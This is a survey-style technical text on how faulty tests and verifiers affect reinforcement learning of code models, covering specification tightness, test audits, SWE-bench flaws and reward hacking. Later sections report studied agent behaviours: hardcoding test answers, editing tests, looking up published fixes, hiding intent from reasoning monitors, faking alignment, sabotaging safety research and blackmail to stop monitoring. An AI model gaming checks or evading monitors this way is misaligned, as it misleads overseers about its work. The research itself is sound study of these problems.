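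Models have recently become good at this. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses the checker's verdicts and explanations as a reward, and adds an integrity audit that can override those verdicts. On held-out DafnyBench tasks, this training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof, the model solved 56.3% of the held-out tasks before training and all of them afterward.

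A proof covers only the behavior that the specification constrains. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. One specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The correct function satisfies it, but so would a function that returns 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The specification `ensures true` is weaker still, since any result satisfies it. On the small task, both the faulty function and its repair would satisfy "the result is the sum of three numbers from the list" for lists with at least three positive numbers, so proving that property would not reveal the fault.

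SpecRL trains a model to write tighter specifications for existing programs. To measure tightness, the system runs the program on an input, replaces the output with one the program would not return for that input, and checks whether the specification rejects the pair of input and wrong output. For the function above, it pairs [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with 14, 100 and 3, and it pairs the empty list, for which the program returns -1, with 99. The weak specification, which applies only to non-empty lists, rejects only the pair with 3. Adding the condition that the result must come from the list makes it reject three of the four pairs.

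A specification earns up to 0.5 for parsing, compiling and passing the proof checker, plus 0.5 times the share of impossible pairs it rejects. The weak specification therefore gets 0.625 and the better one 0.875. Without the second part, both would get the same reward. An explicit rule gives `ensures true` a reward of zero, because otherwise it would score higher than an honest attempt that the checker can't prove.

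Specifications written for existing datasets can be weak too. One, for a function that searches a list for an item by name, requires that any match the function reports exists, but not that the function reports a match when there is one. A function that always reports "not found" would therefore satisfy it. This specification rejected two of eight impossible results, while the one from the trained model rejected all eight.

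On translated contest problems, training raised the share of impossible pairs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of single attempts that passed the proof checker nearly doubled but reached only 10.4%. Building the impossible pairs for about 5,000 programs cost only $250, and training four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours. Scoring the specifications took nearly half the time of each training step, and the proof checker was the slowest part of the scoring.

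SpecRL also measures accuracy against the program rather than against what the program was meant to do. Given the faulty three-line function, an ideal SpecRL model would write that the result is the sum of the three smallest numbers, and the proof would succeed. Using proofs to judge generated code requires a specification that comes from the task description, and someone has to check that the specification includes details such as the word "positive" in this example.

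### When to add a test, repair it or drop the task

Stronger checks take effort, so it helps to know which tasks need them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a low-effort method that samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flags the task if any of them pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. This flagged 77 of 250 MBPP tasks. In later training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

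But failing a new test doesn't prove that a program is wrong. For one model, the same paper examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or resource limits. The figure was 68.8% under the first version of the review rules, and fell as reviewers found more cases in which the test was at fault.

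Validators don't catch every bad input. In the contest data, Zhang and colleagues' validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those they accepted were invalid. In one problem, a program has to work out the lengths of the connections in a network from the sum of the distances from each point to all the others. The problem guarantees that some set of whole-number lengths, each at least 1, fits the sums. One generated test has eight points in a row, with sums of 32 and 28 at the first two. The difference of 4 has to equal six times the first length, so that length can't be a whole number. The validator had checked the shape of the network and the range of the numbers, but not whether a solution existed. The reference solution printed a length of 0, and correct programs that printed anything else failed.

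A valid test can also take a correct program too long to run. A program that tries every combination of three positive numbers solves the small task correctly, but on a list of 1,000 positive numbers it has to try about 166 million combinations. It would probably exceed a ten-second limit, although the task doesn't include a speed requirement.

When a program passes the old tests and fails a new one, the builder can go through these cases in order:

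| What the builder finds | What to do | Example from the small task |
|---|---|---|
| The input is outside the task | Delete the test and tighten the contract | a list containing the text "7" |
| The description allows several answers | Clarify the description or delete the test | [5, 3] |
| The reference gives a wrong answer | Repair the reference and recompute all expected outputs | a reference that returns 4 for [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] |
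| A correct program runs out of time | Shrink the input or raise the limit | 1,000 positive numbers |
| The answer is clear and other correct programs pass | Keep the test | [0.5, 1, 2, 3] |
| No answer can be trusted, or the description can't be fixed | Drop the task | none |

Running the reference solution is the minimum check before keeping any test, since most of the model-written repair tests in Rajan's audit failed it. Agreement among several independent solutions is better evidence that a test is correct. Chambon and colleagues kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on the output, and removed tests on which too many of those solutions timed out.

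A new test that every program fails is harder to handle. Stroebl and colleagues dropped the 28 tasks where this happened across all their models, and the faulty comparison function mostly justified that decision. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* warns that the same pattern appears when a model makes one wrong assumption in every training run. Somebody has to read the task description and work out the answer by hand before deleting the test.

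Dropping tasks is the simplest remedy, but it can shrink a collection severely. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 contest problems and kept 2,723, after removing, among others, those with few correct solutions or too many wrong solutions that passed the tests. A builder with only a few hundred tasks would have too few left after cuts on that scale, and will usually do better to repair descriptions and references by hand.

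## What faulty tests do to the trained model

Repairing tasks by hand is slow, so it helps to know which errors do the most damage in training. This depends on whether the errors persist as well as how often they occur. Random errors, such as timeouts on a busy machine, partly cancel out over a long training run, but persistent ones, such as a gap in a test suite, don't.

### Random errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* measures the effect of random errors by adding them while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP with GRPO. Each time a task comes up, the software has a fixed probability of inverting every test result for the whole group of programs. With accurate results, the trained model passed 89.0% of the tests on held-out problems. With up to 20% of groups inverted, it stayed within 1 point of that figure, and with 30% it lost about 2 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Later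 papers usually cite this work for the claim that 15% noise does little harm. However, the uncertainty is larger than these small differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting the results of single programs did more harm than inverting those of whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score was 86.4% for single programs, compared with 89.1% for whole groups and 90.0% without noise, although the figure for single programs comes from only two runs. One likely reason is the effect on groups in which all eight programs fail every test. Inverting the whole group gives all eight full marks, so their rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from them. If each result instead has a separate 10% chance of being inverted, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program gets full marks and a positive advantage.

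Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when learning should survive random errors. The verifier's usefulness depends on the difference between τ, the share of correct programs that the tests accept, and f, the false-positive rate:

$$J = \tau - f$$

Correct programs earn an average reward of τ and wrong ones earn f, so GRPO favors correct programs as long as J is positive. If w is the share of wrong programs that the model writes for a task, it changes over time as

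$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a positive J, w shrinks toward zero. With J = 0 it has no direction, and with a negative J the wrong programs take over. Tests that reject 40% of correct programs and accept 40% of wrong ones still have J = 0.2, so in theory the model should reach the same final accuracy, only later. The formula also shows that a model that never writes a correct program (w = 1) can't start to learn.

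Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors, and it did switch from improving to getting worse at about J = 0. But real training runs end before a model that learns slowly can catch up. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The survey also describes a mathematics experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were inverted. The theory predicts only slower learning in that case, so some models are clearly less tolerant of errors than the formula suggests.

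### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The theory is reassuring only if τ and f stay roughly constant, but persistent errors can change them. Suppose the test suite for the three-lowest-numbers task contains only the published example, and 30% of the model's programs are correct, 60% are the faulty three-line function, and 10% are wrong in ways the test catches. The false-positive rate is 60/70, or 86%, so J is 0.14 and the theory predicts that training will work.

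It works at first, in that the 10% become rarer. As they disappear, f rises toward 1 and J falls to zero, so learning stops while most of the programs are still wrong. The result could be even worse, because Rad and colleagues also show that among equally rewarded solutions, the one most common at the start (here it would be the faulty function) eventually crowds out the others.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of persistent verifier errors on arithmetic, where every right answer is known. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Training with an accurate verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then built particular mistakes into the verifier.

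False negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models trained this way, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then got better at the math problems.

False positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, after about 50 steps nearly every answer earned a reward, and the models stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so it leveled off at a mediocre score. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies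 of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. For example, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse model. For the word triggers, the outcome depended more on how often the model already used the word and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Using an accurate verifier once every ten steps mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the collapse required using it every two steps.

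A trigger word works on every problem, so a model gets constant practice using it. For code, the closest equivalent is a fault in the shared checking software. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that arose while training a coding agent. The software that read the agent's commands silently repaired malformed ones, so an attempt with bad commands could still earn the full reward. Training on 160 tasks went well until the model had been through them about 42 times, when its success rate began to collapse and formatting problems appeared. When Liu and colleagues added a rule that checked the raw text of each command, the run didn't collapse.

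### Training on MBPP's original tests

Ordinary gaps in a test suite are usually specific to one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports the most careful experiment on how these gaps affect the trained model. It was preregistered, meaning the researcher fixed the design and success criteria before collecting data.

The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests in MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and each version was trained five times with different random seeds. Both versions then wrote programs for 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks, and these programs were scored by the extra tests.

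The version with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training than the other version, but scored 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that the researcher had set in advance. Yet about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong.

Many rewards were wrong, but they did surprisingly little harm. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them. But the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the faulty tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs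 were different. On 9 of the 11 tasks examined, untrained models' programs that passed the original tests produced the same wrong results at least as often as the trained model's did.

The results probably differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because the errors differ in how many tasks they affect. A model that omits the word "positive" on one task gains nothing by doing so on the next, whereas writing "python" is rewarded every time.

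The result is weaker evidence than the small gap suggests, for two reasons. First, both versions improved only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit of training. Second, the extra tests reject some correct programs, so the experiment compares two imperfect suites, and a model trained on accurate verdicts might have done better than either version.

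Faulty tests may have hurt the trained model on tasks where the tests were weakest. On 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests accepted programs that the extra tests rejected, the version trained on the extra tests was 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But this comparison was not part of the preregistered plan, and the difference was reversed in a second model, deepseek-coder-1.3b.

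The main findings held up better. In deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, the average held-out loss also stayed within the limit, and 45% and 63% of the rewarded false positives, respectively, were truly wrong. The share of groups where only false positives passed showed no growth in new 800-step runs with these two models, although a small rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

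These results are for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short functions, and the main comparison ran for only 400 steps. Larger models may react differently, partly because their wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, as Iyengar found on HumanEval.

### Correct fixes that the tests reject

In software projects, false negatives are at least as big a problem. A developer usually writes the tests with the finished fix at hand, so the tests can depend on choices that the bug report never mentions. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the judged tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these faulty tasks tested behavior that the report doesn't ask for. About a fifth required unspecified function names or interfaces, about a fifth required exact wording, and about a fifth required arbitrary design choices. Some tasks could have more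 than one of these faults.

OpenAI found the same faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though three software engineers had reviewed each task considered for the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one.

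| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check behavior missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

One task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it uses that name. Another task comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where the developer fixed three bugs in one pull request and the tests check all three, although the description covers only one.

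The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be faulty.

A model can sometimes pass such tests because it has memorized the published fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it in a later version. Training on tasks with tests like these rewards attempts that use memorized details of the project's history.

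### Hard tasks are often faulty tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, eight times on each task. In a training sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, a fault that changing the task description could not properly repair. Among tasks it solved one to seven times, the share was 20%.

These verdicts came from two AI models, but several checks support the pattern. The models judged the tests without knowing how often the base model had passed. The figures are 68% and 13% when counting only the faults that both models confirmed, and 61% and 21% when using labels that people had made for an earlier project. Two of the researchers examined 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed in 33 cases that neither the bug report nor the project settled what the assertion required.

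Zhang and colleagues found further evidence when they added the missing requirements to task descriptions. The base model then passed each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. When they measured unchanged tasks again, the average stayed the same.

Many trainers discard tasks that the model never solves. Even if this removes most of the faulty tasks, it does little to reduce the effect of faulty tests, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group in which every program fails. In runs on the original sample, faulty tasks that the model never solved supplied 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of those with unequal rewards. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards, and the filter keeps all of these tasks.

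One faulty test comes from pandas, a Python library for data tables. According to the bug report, pandas should warn users who pass an outdated kind of input, but the report doesn't include the warning's text. The hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, and the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed only because of the wording. Under the GRPO calculation above, the two passing attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get -0.58. Training therefore pushes the model toward the developers' wording and penalizes four fixes that met the bug report's requirements.

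Faulty tests can also reward work that nobody requested. One task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, is to split long results from one function into pages. The tests require the same change to a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

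### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks to see whether such faults affect the trained model. The first two sets, original and audited, had the same mix of difficulty. The third replaced the original tasks that the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved, and the fourth added tests to the audited tasks to guard against false positives. The researchers did three training runs of 80 steps on each set. The table gives the average share of attempts that solved a held-out task.

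| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks improved scores by 2.4 points more than training on the original ones on SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro. With three runs per task set, each difference is a little under two standard errors, so neither would be convincing alone. Averaged over both benchmarks, the difference is nearly three standard errors, and every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Removing the never-solved tasks didn't help on average.

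The difference appeared late enough that a short trial run could easily have missed it. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the model trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the one trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

It's less clear why the audited tasks worked better. The audit removed tasks that rewarded the wrong details, but it also replaced impossible tasks with hard ones the model could eventually solve, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the experiment mostly measures the value of replacing bad tasks rather than repairing them.

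The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees. A cheaper audit might do nearly as well, since a single model's rating, made without running any code, matched the final verdict on 91% to 95% of tasks. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks chosen by such a rating.

### Adding tests against false positives

The SWE-Gym tests also accept many wrong fixes. Of 1,854 different patches that passed on the audited tasks, at least 26.1% broke something that had worked before. Zhang and colleagues turned the failures they found into 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks, and trained on this stricter set. One score fell by 0.1 points (before rounding) and the other rose by 1.1 points, both well within the variation between runs (last two rows of the table).

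On the 143 tasks, the model trained with the new, stricter tests earned about 13 points less reward than the model trained without them. But when Zhang and colleagues regraded the second model's patches with the new tests, its score fell by about as much. In the two runs the researchers could compare, training with the new tests raised the pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points, so the tests lowered the scores without changing the model's behavior much.

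False positives may still be harmful despite this result. The new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, and nearly three quarters of the tasks had no new tests. The benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so a model that wrote fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

*Arctic-SWE* tested stronger suites on a much larger scale and found a benefit. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual admission check, 5,351 (30%) gave the full reward to a plausible but wrong patch written from the bug report alone. Liu and colleagues kept these tasks and strengthened their tests. They report that this improved held-out performance, as did filtering out faulty tasks and rewriting 1,233 unclear descriptions. As in the SWE-Gym experiment, the stronger tests lowered the success rate on the training tasks.

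The two findings are compatible. According to Zhang and colleagues, all 4,889 tasks in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests known to be too loose, compared with 143 of the 512 tasks in their own. But the *Arctic-SWE* comparison rests on single runs, and the variation between the SWE-Gym runs was often larger than the effects being measured. The safest reading is that stronger tests may help when they cover most of the training data.

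*Arctic-SWE* also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on one collection with its original tests, after fixing faults in the training software. This raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training on the cleaned-up combination of three collections brought it to 65.0%. Both versions scored 38.3% on the first edition of SWE-bench Pro. The two runs used different tasks, so the 3-point difference on Verified doesn't isolate the effect of better tests, but most of the improvement came without them.

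Faulty tests in the benchmarks make these comparisons harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after a review found roughly 30% of its tasks flawed. Zhang and colleagues used a later, repaired edition, so their result on that benchmark is more trustworthy.

### An inference about ILF-Code

These findings point to a possible weakness in ILF-Code, though nobody has tested this inference. Chen and colleagues collected feedback only on tasks the model had failed 30 times out of 30. If faulty tests are most common among tasks a model never solves, this rule selects for them. Suppose 5% of MBPP's 974 tasks, or about 49, had tests that no reasonable program could pass. All of them would be among the 321 tasks the model never solved, and they would make up about 15% of those tasks.

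The real share is probably far below the 74% in SWE-Gym. MBPP's tests are simple function calls, and the prompt includes one of them, which at least gives the model the function's name and the form of its input.

Requiring annotators to write a repair that passed all the tests gave some further protection, because a task with an impossible test would have dropped out. But the annotators could also see the tests, and the list-counting task described earlier suggests that some repairs met requirements missing from the description. A passing repair therefore shows that a program can satisfy the tests, but not that someone who had read only the description would have written it.

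## Models that pass the tests without doing the task

The faulty three-line function passes the published example by accident, because the model left out the "positive" condition and the test doesn't check for it. Suppose a model instead writes a program that returns 37 for the published list and 0 for everything else. Both programs are false positives and earn the same reward, but the second isn't an attempt at the task. It is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task.

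### Honest mistakes and exploits

Recognizing test inputs works on any task whose tests the model can see. Reward hacks on coding tasks fall into three broad kinds:

- fitting the visible cases, so that the program gives the expected results without solving the general problem
- altering the tests or the software that runs them
- looking up the finished solution, online or in the project's own history

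A solution the agent looked up is usually correct, so it isn't a false positive in the sense used so far, and better tests won't reject it. *The Verification Horizon* still counts it as reward hacking because of how the agent got it. Training reinforces the steps that led to the reward, so the model learns to search for published fixes instead of debugging.

The line between a poor attempt and an exploit isn't always clear. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. They counted "heuristic solutions" separately, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time and hardcoded test answers 2.1% of the time, so how often it hacked depends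 on whether heuristic solutions count as hacks.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem's rules. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Nine problems is a very small sample, but Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI showed the same pattern. When the tests reject correct programs, an agent may be unable to pass without cheating, so faulty tests probably cause some of the hacking as well as penalizing good code.

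*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this effect to measure hacking without having to judge each program. It changes the tests for ordinary tasks so that no correct program can pass. In the three-lowest-numbers task, one version might change the expected answer for the published list from 37 to 38, so that any program that passes must contradict the description. The other version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

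### What the Qwen Team's agents did

In June 2026, the Qwen Team reported how often its coding agent behaved in ways that could lead to a pass without honest debugging. An automated review of attempts on training tasks looked for seven behaviors:

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
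| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| All attempts | | 59.99% |

Only the two kinds of outside lookup were associated with an above-average pass rate. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its earlier protections, such as deleting later versions from the project history, had removed much of the benefit of the other behaviors. That may be right, but agents may also be more likely to alter tests when stuck on a hard task, so runs with altered tests would have a lower pass rate whether or not the protections worked. All the correlations were weak, ranging from -0.113 to +0.054.

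These behaviors are also only warning signs. In one published example, an agent noted that it shouldn't change the tests, then put a new file in the test folder to reproduce the bug, as human developers routinely do.

### Monitoring the agent's actions

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. The monitor records each attempt's commands, network access, file edits and final patch, and compares them with a list of risky patterns. Any attempt that matches a pattern receives a penalty. A model regularly reviews a sample of new attempts, and the team adds any recurring shortcuts to the list.

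In the results, a "hacked" solution is one that passes the tests and also triggers the monitor. A "clean" solution passes without triggering it.

| Benchmark | Hacked, without monitor | Hacked, with monitor | Clean, without monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% | 0.70% | 36.49% | 64.98% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% | 0.84% | 50.73% | 66.33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% | 0.13% | 33.43% | 50.27% |
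| Average | 28.57% | 0.56% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The weakness of this comparison is that the same monitor sets the training penalty and defines the score. A model that has learned to avoid the listed patterns will have a low hacked rate even if it has found an unlisted shortcut.

The total pass rate, found by adding the hacked and clean averages, was also lower with the monitor (61.1%) than without it (68.8%). Clean solutions replaced nearly three quarters of the hacked ones, and the rest had no clean replacement. This is a good trade, but the 20-point rise in clean solutions overstates the gain in skill, since the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut.

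The training curves are stronger evidence for monitoring. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the clean rate fell sharply, so a team that watched only the pass rate could have missed the problem.

*The Verification Horizon* credits the fall in hacking to the monitor and a quality filter in its introduction, but the table compares only runs with and without the monitor. The filter uses a model to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests. In separate runs, it improved scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left SWE-bench Verified about the same. The Qwen Team doesn't report how the filter alone affected hacking.

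Penalties can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of hack, compared with 60% for a monitor given only actions and outputs. But when the model was trained strongly against the monitor, it kept hacking and learned to keep its intent out of its reasoning. The Qwen monitor relies on logged actions, which are harder to disguise because a download, for example, appears in the log whatever the model writes about it.

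### When training increases hacking

In other experiments, models hacked much more often as training went on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained with a grader that didn't detect changes to unit tests. By the end of training, the model hacked about 80% of the time, while a baseline model almost never attempted to. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in hackable coding environments, and its hack rate on ImpossibleBench's contest problems rose from 3% to 38%.

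*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the MBPP experiment from the previous section, found no such growth in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A targeted scan of their rewarded false positives also found no signs of deliberate hacks.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the small models had far fewer opportunities to cheat. They wrote one short function at a time and had no tools for editing test files or searching for a published fix. Khursheed and colleagues' agents worked over many turns in environments chosen because they could be hacked. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model tries, so if none of the eight samples contains an exploit, there is no exploit to reward.

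An agent can also use the same lookup on every task, while the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. The MBPP result is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily learn to hack just because its tests are weak, at least over 400 steps, but we can infer little from it about a large agent with a command line.

### Broader misbehavior

Learning to hack tests can also change how a model behaves outside programming. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models by reinforcement learning in production coding environments that could be hacked. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also pretended to share their trainers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. As OpenAI's o3-mini learned to hack, it similarly became more deceptive about its tool use and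 more likely to sabotage oversight, while the baseline model improved on both measures.

Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the countermeasures Anthropic tested. The trainer states in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but the idea is that it no longer associates hacking with bad behavior in general.

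Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 contest problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at possible hacks. In runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up hacking almost every time, and its broader misbehavior rose as the hacking began. Misbehavior did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The evaluation scenarios included chances to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking the rules. With inoculation prompts, the hacking models misbehaved about as little as models that hadn't learned to hack.

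However, another replication that Jose and Stastny cite found no measurable benefit from these prompts, so the effect may depend on the model. Inoculation also doesn't improve the code, because the model keeps hacking. When Jose and Stastny trained models in a version of the same environment with the exploits fixed, the models didn't learn to hack and also misbehaved less.

Attempts to prepare a model before this training have done worse. Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, but after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than a model without this preparation. Khursheed and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss-20b to follow rules that included never gaming an evaluation. It still learned to hack coding tasks, and monitors caught fewer of its hacks than they did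 for the model trained without the rules.

Most of these experiments used environments that were easy to hack, and some gave the model hints, so they don't show how often ordinary training has such effects. Accidentally rewarding honest mistakes may not have these effects at all. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that nothing about its false positives suggests cheating, but it didn't test whether this matters.

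### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on released models with fixed weights. Most agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench problem whose tests included one wrong expected value, along with instructions not to write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the test.

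Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, with each program labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team members also cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

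Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record (34%) also cheated. Even a rejected cheat gives other agents a working method, and in these experiments no honest program could pass. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted.

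Cheating carried over to new problems, mostly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when Vaid gave such networks a different problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

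These experiments matter for training because filtered imitation trains models on accepted work, which can include cheats. Vaid does not settle whether an accepted cheat in a training set causes lasting misbehavior, and recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Signs to watch during training

One warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while results on held-out tests stay flat. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and held-out test scores on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores were often much lower. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although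 size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which is clearly a hack. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. However, features that work alone but fail together may just be unfinished. In the MBPP experiment, the weaker tests raised the reward without improving held-out results, but the model showed no sign of deliberate hacking.

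Held-out tests also miss some exploits. A solution that the model looked up passes them because it is correct. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which Claude Code's heuristic programs passed both the visible and held-out tests without solving the problem in general.

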